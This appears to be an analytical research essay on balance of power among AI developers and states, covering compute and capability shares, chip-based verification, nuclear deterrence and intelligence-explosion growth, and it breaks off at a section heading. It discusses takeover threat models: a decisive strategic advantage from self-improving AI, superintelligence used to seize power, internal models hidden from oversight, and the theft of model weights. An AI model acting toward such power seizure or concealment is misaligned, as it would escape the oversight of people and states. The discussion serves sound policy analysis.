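In Niou and Ordeshook's theory, actors can restore a balance by giving each other resources. An AI leader would find this difficult, because a rival that received a copy of its best model could remove the safeguards or pass the model on. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that could solve this problem. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors and encrypts whatever goes in and out. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys.

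A leader could then let its model run on chips in a rival's country. The rival could use the model privately but not copy or modify it, and the leader could not take it back. This resembles A's gift of 2 units to B in the investment example, but the leader loses less than it would by giving up a province, because it keeps its own model. Nobody has yet built chips secure enough for this, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security.

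In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) call such arrangements "balance of power guarantees" and list seven kinds. States could limit the computing power or data used in training, the total computing power in their data centres, the measured abilities of their models, or the size of their armed forces. They could also share access to the best models, give each other vetoes, or develop AI jointly. None of these fully secures the balance. For example, a state with more chips can run more copies of a shared model.

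Vetoes matter most in a system with several powers. If every power must approve changes to the rules built into the chips, no coalition can use those changes against another power, however weak. If three of five approvals are enough, any three powers can impose rules on the other two, much as winning coalitions can ignore dispensable actors. But unanimity would be slow, and the power most willing to take risks could block a restriction that all the others wanted. A power that found a way around the rules could also veto the changes needed to stop it, while the others were still bound.

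Aarne and Petrie also consider a pair of processors that check each other, each built by one of two hostile blocs. Countries outside both blocs could trust the result as long as they trusted the blocs not to collude. A third power would therefore face the familiar risk of the other two combining against it.

To find out whether states would keep such an agreement, Aarne and Petrie use a model with two players. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 and winning a race is worth U, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If d is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe and q is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe, the agreement is stable when

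U(1 − d)q < 1.

With U at 1.5 and d at 10 per cent, a state will break the agreement only if q is above 74 per cent. They acknowledge that giving defeat the same value as a catastrophe makes agreements look somewhat more stable than they are.

U may also be larger when there are more powers. If a state values resources in proportion to how much it has, winning everything is worth twice its present share when there are two equal powers, and five times its share when there are five. With the same 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, two equal powers will keep the agreement as long as q is below 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in an even race. Five will keep it only if q is below 22 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in an even race. Verification would therefore have to detect cheating much faster to keep five powers in the agreement than to keep two.

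### No model with alliances and shifting power

As of early December 2026, no published model of AI competition appears to combine more than two actors, alliances and changes in relative strength. *Racing to the Precipice* allows any number of teams, but they cannot form alliances and their capabilities never change. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) allows any number of companies, which can overtake each other but cannot form alliances. In each round, a company chooses only between safe work, which advances it 1 step, and unsafe work, which advances it 1.5 steps but adds to its own risk of losing everything. The Greenland simulation has an alliance but is about territory, and the models by Fudenberg and Koh, Root, and Roussel and colleagues have only two players.

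Niou and Ordeshook's 1987 model of investment comes closer than any of these, but it is not about AI, and no actor's investment in it can cause a disaster for the others.

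## What counts as power for an AI developer or state

Niou and Ordeshook could test whether an actor is essential because they gave each actor a single quantity of resources. To apply their theorems to AI, one has to choose a quantity that meets four conditions. Each actor's amount must be a single number. Allies' amounts must add up, so that partners with 35 and 25 units are as strong as one actor with 60. Actors must be able to transfer the quantity, with the receiver gaining what the giver loses. Finally, whoever has more of it must win.

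None of the obvious candidates meets all four demands. The judgements in this table are the author's own.

| Candidate | One number? | Adds up across allies? | Transferable? | Decides who wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Roughly | Yes | Yes, by sale or lease | In part |
| Model capability | Only on a chosen index | No | By copying, so the giver keeps it | More than computing capacity does |
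| Algorithmic knowledge | No | Only where allies know different things | By copying | Often |
| Data | No | Only where it does not overlap | By copying | In part |
| Skilled people | Only as a headcount | Mostly | Only if they agree to move | In part |
| Money | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only through what it buys |
| Energy | Yes | Yes | Slowly | No, but a shortage can lose |
| Use in the economy or armed forces | No | In part | Hardly at all | Probably the most |

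Averaging several candidates, as the Composite Index of National Capability does with steel and soldiers, would require weights that nobody knows how to choose.

### Computing capacity by company and country

Computing capacity comes closest to what the theorems need. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100. Epoch AI warns that peak speed does not perfectly reflect how chips perform in real work, so the unit is approximate.

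Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five American developers were using in December 2025. The last column is the author's calculation.

| Developer | Thousands of H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 26 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 19 |
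| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 16 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | 10 |

Under Niou and Ordeshook's first theorem, these figures make all five developers essential, again by the author's calculation. If SpaceXAI, the smallest, stays out, the others can split into OpenAI and Meta with 2.74 million units and Google DeepMind and Anthropic with 2.77 million. A majority takes more than about 3.06 million, so neither side has one and SpaceXAI can decide which side wins. But the estimates are too uncertain for much confidence in this result. If Google DeepMind is at the top of its range and Meta has 1.1 million units, SpaceXAI is no longer essential.

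Developers can transfer computing capacity quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed this year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second data centre from xAI (now SpaceXAI), for up to $15 billion a year in total. If those 300,000 units had moved to Anthropic in December 2025, SpaceXAI would have become dispensable, because any split of the other four developers into two sides would have given one side a majority. The margin is less than 10,000 units, so this is weak evidence about SpaceXAI's real position, but it shows that a single contract can be large enough to change whether a developer is needed for a majority.

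However, a developer that rents computing capacity holds it less securely than a state holds territory, because it can lose the capacity when a lease ends, without being conquered or giving it away. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* attributes virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use to their cloud partners. Google is both a main supplier to Anthropic and one of its main rivals.

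Counting AI chips by owner instead of user removes OpenAI and Anthropic from the list and adds Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Google leads this list with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). An article on longform.social gives Epoch's estimates for the others as just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle.

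The right total for calculating each developer's share is also unclear. Epoch thinks the five developers in the table probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If the total includes the remaining capacity, all five together would not be a winning coalition.

Among states, the United States is predominant if it can command its companies' chips. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent. The Chinese figure leaves out capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad and smuggled chips, which one estimate puts at more than 100,000 in 2024 alone. Segal's figures, which measure clusters of chips, also show the United States as predominant, so the AI world is not bipolar when power is measured in chips.

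Computing capacity does not reliably decide who has the best model. Google DeepMind had a third more than Anthropic in December 2025, but Anthropic's best public model now ranks higher. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said people often overestimate how much computation the company's models need. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

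### Three companies measured two ways

The balance of power among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic depends on how power is measured. They hold 39, 35 and 26 per cent of their combined computing capacity, close to the 40, 35 and 25 units of actors A, B and C. For capability, Artificial Analysis gives Anthropic's best public model 65 points and Google's newest 61. OpenAI's model ranks between them, so this example assumes it has 63.

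An index also needs a zero point, and the choice is arbitrary. One could count every point. One could also count only points above 50, roughly the score of the best open-weight model in late October, because an ability anyone can download gives no company an advantage. A third option is to count only points above 60, on the view that only the very latest abilities matter. The table shows the author's calculations of each company's share, in per cent.

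| Company | Computing capacity | All index points | Points above 50 | Points above 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 39 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Google | 35 | 32 | 28 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 26 | 34 | 38 | 56 |
| Essential actors | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Anthropic is the weakest of the three by computing capacity and the strongest by capability. If the scores are measured from a zero point above 59, it becomes predominant, even though the models are the same. The computing figures are eleven months older than the scores, which may explain some of the difference between the first column and the other three, but not the differences among those three.

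The number of powers also depends on the measure. By computing capacity there are five, because Meta and SpaceXAI also count. By capability there are three or one, depending on where the scale's zero point is set. If China's Moonshot were added as a fourth actor, no winning coalition would need it, even if it scored 50. Moonshot and Anthropic would have 115 points together, fewer than the 124 of OpenAI and Google.

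### Why benchmark scores cannot be added

These shares have a more basic problem, which is that model scores can't be added together. If two companies with scores of 65 and 63 share everything, they have the model that scores 65 and perhaps some useful knowledge from the other, not a model that scores 128. The strength of a coalition is then close to that of its strongest member. If it were exactly that, balancing would be useless, because no coalition could defeat the leader, and a company one point ahead would be as safe as one with more than half of all resources.

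Equal differences in score do not represent equal differences in ability either. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25 per cent. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent, GPT-4 scored 86.4 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2. Because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, a score much above 93 is impossible without cheating. The small gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 partly reflects the test's limits.

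The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of this by combining many benchmarks on a common scale. But if every leading model scores around 150, dividing each score by the total will always make the developers look nearly equal. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 154, with a range of about 151.5 to 158.4.

A single number also hides how uneven AI capabilities are. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls them "jagged" because leading systems can answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture. Which model would win a conflict therefore depends on what the conflict requires.

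### Knowledge, people, money and use

Algorithmic knowledge, the methods for training and running better models, may matter as much as chips. But a company that shares a method still has it, so sharing increases total power. Suppose A, B and C have 40, 35 and 25 units of power, and A teaches C enough to raise it to 40. The total is now 115, and A's share falls from 40 to 35 per cent although it has lost nothing. The same happens with data and copied model weights, but two companies that have both collected most of the public web gain little by pooling their data.

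Skilled people are harder to transfer because they decide where to work. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages to recruit them. A government may also be unable to keep the people it trains. Segal writes that China trains close to half of the world's top researchers but that the United States attracts the most talented.

Money can be pooled without loss and transferred easily, but it is useful only when spent. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on computing capacity in 2026, about triple what it spent in 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. When both companies try to buy chips at once, part of their money only raises the price, and the hourly price of renting a chip has risen about 30 per cent this year.

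Energy is more a limit on AI developers than a source of strength. OpenAI's data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Anthropic's could draw 1.4, according to an internal OpenAI memo. OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled that year while its electrical capacity tripled, because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity.

How widely factories, laboratories and armed forces use AI probably comes closest to determining who wins. An army gains little from a capable model that its officers do not know how to use. Segal reports that middle powers such as India, Japan and the Gulf states hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter as much as inventing it. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that more than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably fewer than 10 per cent did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.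 These shares count students who use AI for homework as well as engineers who use it to design missiles, so they are a poor measure of military strength. A country also cannot transfer its habits of using AI to an ally as it can money or chips.

### Companies and the states that can overrule them

Niou and Ordeshook admit that treating even a country as a single actor is a simplification. AI companies are harder to treat this way, because the actor may be the company or the state whose laws it has to obey.

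Events in 2026 support both answers. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A presidential order that month proposed a "voluntary framework" to give the government early access to the strongest models, but a Lawfare analysis in October described the result as a licensing system in practice.

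In September the government took a much lighter approach. President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it left the companies to police themselves.

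The June order shows that the state can take a model off the market, but not that it can direct what a company builds, and Anthropic presumably kept the models it withdrew. The government also pays for little of the work. It invested about $3.3 billion in nondefence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Segal thinks the companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing capacity or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules, as a great power might.

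Perhaps companies are the actors in ordinary competition, and the American state can become the actor in an emergency. The number of powers could then fall suddenly without any growth, theft or conquest. Five essential American developers would become parts of one predominant state as soon as the government took control of their computing capacity. Foreign governments would have to plan for this even while the companies still competed, and they could rely less on a company's promise because Washington could overrule it.

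### Unreleased models and the dispute over perplexity

AI developers know each other's strength less exactly than the actors in the theorems do, because public rankings cover only released models. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published results for three internal models, from August, September and November. 机器之心 reports that the November model is well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November.

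An actor with hidden strength can defeat a coalition that looks large enough to stop it. Suppose A appears to have 40 units but actually has 65, while B has 35 and C has 25. B and C expect their combined 60 units to stop A, but A is already stronger than both together. B's last-minute rescue of C in Wagner's game would fail for the same reason.

A shared measure might reduce this uncertainty. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one that developers could use to compare models and set common safety standards. He also published OpenAI's results, acknowledging that they would show competitors where the company stood.

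Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model assigns a probability p to the token that really comes next. Over N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's scores, where lower is better, as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the third model.

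OpenAI's leaders want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these leaders call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". They do not propose a first limit or specify who would check compliance.

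Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disagreed with using perplexity as the basis for a limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary, gives some of Anthropic's published figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a log-perplexity of about 0.90, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a better log-perplexity than any of them, 0.876, but scores 137, below both o1 and o3.

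Kaplan is therefore right that perplexity can rank two models in the wrong order. Comparing companies by perplexity is even harder. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that developers use different data and divide text into tokens differently, which changes the scores. Perplexity scores, like benchmark scores, also can't be added together to measure the combined power of allies.

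A cap on perplexity could still be useful as one limit among several, and Kaplan offered to collaborate on shared measures. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that when perplexity stayed the same, open-weight models became more capable about half as fast as the best open-weight models did overall. If the same is true of closed models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, which would be a considerable slowdown but not a pause. It would also affect companies unequally, because one that was better at reinforcement learning could keep improving while its rivals did not.

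### More than half of AI resources against a nuclear power

The United States has been predominant in computing capacity since at least 2025, but it cannot eliminate China, which has nuclear weapons. Either AI resources are the wrong measure of power, or they have not yet affected military power.

The case against AI dominance ever being enough rests on how few weapons a state needs to retaliate. Suppose a state has hidden 100 warheads and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five survive, and the chance that the attacker destroys them all is only 0.6 per cent. That chance rises to 37 per cent if the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each warhead, and even at 99.9 per cent it is only 90 per cent. An attacker with a better model would also need sensors, missiles and submarines for the model to direct. These take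 years to build, and the weaker state could use that time to hide its weapons better.

The opposing view is that a large enough lead in AI would make a different kind of attack possible. The calculation assumes that each warhead survives or fails separately, but one flaw in the system that sends launch orders could disable all of them at once. AI might also find a reliable way to track every submarine. Segal warns that developers with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks or design new weapons to seize power. Because of this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues want nuclear-armed states to threaten sabotage before a rival gets that far. A dominant state might not need to attack if its economic and political influence let it extract one concession after another, as in Fearon's model of gradual decline without war.

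The sceptics have the better case for now, since no state has shown that it can disarm a major nuclear power, with or without AI. The other view becomes more plausible if AI systems can discover weaknesses that human planners have missed. But holding half of all AI resources has no special importance under either view. A state with 45 per cent might be the first to discover how to find a rival's last submarine, which a state with 80 per cent might still be unable to do.

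## Self-improving AI and the arithmetic of diverging growth

OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in 2025, and at that pace any list of developers' shares goes out of date within months. Niou and Ordeshook's test of which actors are essential applies to the division of resources at one moment, but that division keeps changing when actors grow at different rates. A system that passes the test today may have a predominant actor next year without any attack, theft or merger.

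### How long a leader takes to pass half

Suppose a leader holds a share s of all resources and grows faster than everyone else by a continuous rate of g per year. The ratio of its resources to those of all the others together starts at s/(1 − s) and grows by a factor of e^(gt) in t years. The leader has exactly half when this ratio reaches 1, which happens after

t = ln((1 − s)/s) / g years.

Here g is the difference between the growth rates of two quantities. Their ratio rises by about 11 per cent a year when g is 0.1 and by 65 per cent when g is 0.5, and it nearly triples each year when g is 1.0.

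| Leader's share at the start | g = 0.1 | g = 0.5 | g = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 years | 2.2 years | 13 months |
| 40% | 4.1 years | 10 months | 5 months |
| 45% | 2 years | 5 months | 10 weeks |
| 49% | 5 months | 1 month | 2 weeks |

A modest-looking difference in growth rates can be enough for one developer to overtake all its rivals combined. OpenAI had 28 per cent of the computing capacity of the five large American developers in December 2025. If it kept quadrupling its capacity every year while the other four tripled theirs, g would be 0.29 and OpenAI would have more than half of the total in a little over three years, even though its rivals' capacity would have grown more than 30-fold.

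The advantage does not have to last, because only the product of g and time matters. For a leader with 40 per cent to pass 50 per cent, that product has to reach 0.41. Four months at a g of 1.0 would bring the leader to 48 per cent, and it would stay there if its rivals then matched its growth. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether a growth advantage tends to shrink or grow over time.

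### The debate of 2008 and the returns to research

The British mathematician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one AI project could pull far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world before anyone could respond. Hanson thought progress comes from many innovations, which spread through trade and imitation, so even very fast growth would be shared across much of the economy.

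The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls the outcome Yudkowsky feared a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. He thought that whether one project gets such a lead depends on how long the rapid growth lasts compared with the usual gap between competing projects. In a model where the larger side always wins, holding more than half of all resources is enough for a decisive strategic advantage, though in reality it may take far more.

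Economists have since turned part of this dispute into a question about one number. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the growth of software quality, A, as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to the level of software, A. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so its path depends on the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Growth speeds up if r is above 1, fades if r is below 1, and continues at the same rate if r is exactly 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the first two cases "foom" and "fizzle", terms it borrows from the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

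Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a day's work by one AI researcher takes about 500,000. If expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

The best available estimates of r, for three subfields of AI research, lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging them gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. The equation implies infinite progress after 19 months, so it must break down at some point. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI reaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

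These estimates are weak evidence. For one of the three subfields, the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71, a range that includes both a quick fizzle and an explosion. The estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which argues that the debate rests on poor data and badly specified models. Computing capacity was growing quickly in the years the estimates cover, so some of the gains credited to software may have come from chips, which would make r look too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make r look too low.

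Even a high r might not be enough to sustain the acceleration. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, a fixed stock of chips would stop it, and nobody outside the companies has the data to tell whether experiments do have to grow this way. Training runs can also take three months or more, which could slow progress. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a follow-up to a 2025 argument by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, gives a 60 per cent chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one, and a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. Three years of progress in one would be a much smaller shock than Yudkowsky had in mind, but it could still upset a balance between rivals who are months apart.

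### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In August 2026 Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the company measured this. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how the staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated that work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means that AI did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. More than 90 per cent of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but none was fully autonomous.

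A company's model was therefore grading its own contribution, though the rise over six months is too large to be mainly due to generous marking. A more serious problem is that the share of work AI does doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. For research to go ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90 per cent of the work instantly. The amount of code produced doesn't measure research speed either. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, but also that AI could not yet develop its own successor and would not inevitably do so.

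Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), was more cautious. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

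The two statements may both be true. Kavukcuoglu was speaking eight weeks later, when newer models were in use. Also, as new ideas become harder to find, a laboratory needs more and more research labour to keep up the same pace. AI could be supplying that labour and so be a major reason why progress has not slowed, without having made it faster.

AI is also uneven at research. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems working on their own have found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts, and an automated pipeline wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. If tasks like these stay hard to automate, they could delay the rest of the research process.

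Nobody has measured r in a laboratory where AI leads most of the research, because no such laboratory exists yet, though one may soon. Chan and colleagues point out that the length of task AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, and at that rate AI could complete projects lasting several months by mid-2028.

### What a gap of four months is worth

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models are usually in months. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that puts open models four months behind the best closed ones. Most of the best open models are Chinese, so that estimate is a fair guide to the national gap. It roughly agrees with the 93 days that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro took to match an earlier American model. Both figures leave out unreleased models, so the real gap is probably longer, unless Chinese developers are holding back as much as Anthropic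 and OpenAI.

A follower can stay the same number of months behind while the leader's advantage in strength grows. If the follower reaches each level of software quality exactly four months after the leader, and quality has been doubling every 4.5 months, the leader's software is 1.9 times as good. The table shows the author's calculation of this ratio after the leader fully automates its research, using the equation above and assuming that the follower does the same four months later.

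| Months since the leader automated its research | Growth fades (λ − β = −0.39) | Growth is steady (λ = β) | Growth speeds up (λ − β = 0.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 17 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 17 |

If two followers are each four months behind the leader and each have as many chips as it does, the leader starts with 48 per cent of the three actors' AI research labour. If growth speeds up, the leader's share passes half after about six months, even though both followers are still four months behind. If growth slows, the leader's share falls, and a balance among the three becomes easier to keep. So two people who agree that China is four months behind can reasonably disagree about whether that is dangerous.

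This calculation adds the followers' research labour together, which makes more sense than adding benchmark scores but is still doubtful. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it does per unit of computing power. Models that ignore this difference imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. This is implausible according to the paper, and I think most people who have managed researchers would agree. If capability is what counts, B and C cannot match A's best AI researchers by running a larger number of weaker ones, so their coalition is weaker than its share suggests.

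### Economies that outgrow each other

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to whole economies. If AI and robots can do all human work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output, so larger economies grow faster. In the essay's simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output.

Suppose A, B and C have outputs of 40, 35 and 25 and do not trade. By the time A has quadrupled its output to 160, B has reached about 102 and C 47, so A has 52 per cent of the total. But if B and C trade freely with each other, they grow as one economy of 60 units, which is larger than A's and so grows faster. By the time their combined output has doubled to 120, A has reached only 60, and its share has fallen from 40 to 33 per cent. B and C can therefore balance A without fighting it, by opening their markets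 to each other and closing them to A.

Forethought therefore concludes that a country can outgrow the world only if it, or the trading bloc it belongs to, starts with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would bring the American share to about 70 per cent.

The essay also considers whether members of a winning bloc would hold back for fear of being outgrown next. If 51 of 100 equal people outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. The group shrinks as in Riker's system, but without battles. Foresight might prevent this, as it does in the model of juntas by Acemoglu and colleagues. Forethought doubts that it would, because a shared ideology could keep the bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of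 its economy from breaking away.

It treats imitation as a more serious obstacle. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, for instance by distillation, and the leader's own companies would compete to sell its technology abroad. Stopping them would require a large, well-coordinated effort and make the country poorer in the short run. Hanson's side of the 2008 debate holds up fairly well on this point.

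Overtaking everyone else would be harder still for a single company. Everyone else owns roughly $400 trillion. If the company had a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and machines, it would have to double its stock every month to overtake them within nine months. Forethought calls this unlikely but plausible. Its essay deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would intervene by force, which is the subject of Niou and Ordeshook's theory.

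### Whether rivals could still stop the leader

In that theory, rivals always stop any actor that would otherwise become predominant, because they know how fast it will grow, they can transfer resources, and they can act before its investments pay off. All three conditions are doubtful for AI.

Rivals would have trouble seeing the lead because companies use their best systems internally first. Chan and colleagues note that existing reporting rules either do not properly cover this use or do not say what companies must report. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic concedes that the world cannot see what happens inside AI laboratories and promises to give outside evaluators access to its own, though this would help the public more than it would help Beijing.

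Counting chips would not be enough either. Aarne and Petrie propose international registers of chip factories and data centres, with inspectors taking apart one in every thousand security devices. Inspectors would then have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered devices. But a software-driven explosion needs no additional chips, so a leader could pull ahead even if every register were accurate.

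Even if rivals could see the present lead, they would not know how fast it will grow. If they think that g is 0.2 when it is really 1.0, they will expect a leader with 40 per cent to take two years to pass half, when it will actually take five months. The leader may not know g either, because r is so uncertain. Rivals could just as easily overestimate g and attack a project that was about to stall.

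The second condition is that the leader can give its rivals something useful. A single gift does little to offset a higher growth rate. If A hands over 3 of its 40 units when g is 1.0, it passes half after 6.4 months instead of 4.9. To stay at half with a g of 0.5, it would have to give away about 1 per cent of the world's resources every month. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum essay, describes a state whose rivals discover its secret project. The state pacifies them with token concessions and uses the extra months to finish the project.

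Sharing the research methods themselves would work much better. It would bring g down to zero, and the leader would still have the methods it shared. But the leader would have to share each new method too, and its rivals could not easily tell whether they had received the latest one, so every discovery would raise Powell's commitment problem again.

A g of 0.1 leaves four years, which is enough to build data centres, open markets and negotiate alliances. With only five months, a rival that noticed the lead after two months and started a three-month training run would finish just as the leader passed half. Governments can be much slower. According to *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, the first foreign inspections of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme came two years after a defector revealed it. A response delayed by two years would come too late for any g above 0.2.

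Rivals that do see the lead in time may have reason to attack. If a war would destroy 10 per cent of the benefits, Powell's threshold for preventive war between very patient states is a shift of about 11 percentage points in the chance of winning. If that chance equals a side's share of resources and all the rivals are treated as one state, a leader that starts with 40 per cent gains 2 points in a year when g is 0.1, 12 points when it is 0.5 and 24 when it is 1.0. The last two shifts exceed the threshold, so by this rough calculation better information makes war more likely when growth rates are far apart, although it keeps the peace when they are close.

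These figures may understate how long rivals have, because research labour does not immediately produce military strength. Even very capable AI would have to wait for experiments, materials and factories. Forethought originally expected factories and machines to double about once a year just after AI could do all human work, though it now thinks a software explosion could make this faster. At one doubling a year, a leader that gained more than half of the world's AI research labour in five months would still need years to build up an arsenal. Cyberattacks are an exception, since they need hardly any factories.

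## Stolen weights and copied capabilities as sudden shifts of power

A rival that cannot catch up in time through its own research might instead steal the leader's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, estimates that the weights of today's leading models fill a file of several terabytes, which is hard but not impossible to steal. The thief would have the model's abilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it.

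Niou and Ordeshook's theory has no equivalent of copying a model, because an actor in it can take resources from another only by leaving the other with less. The owner of a copied model still has it, so total resources grow.

### A copy instead of a transfer

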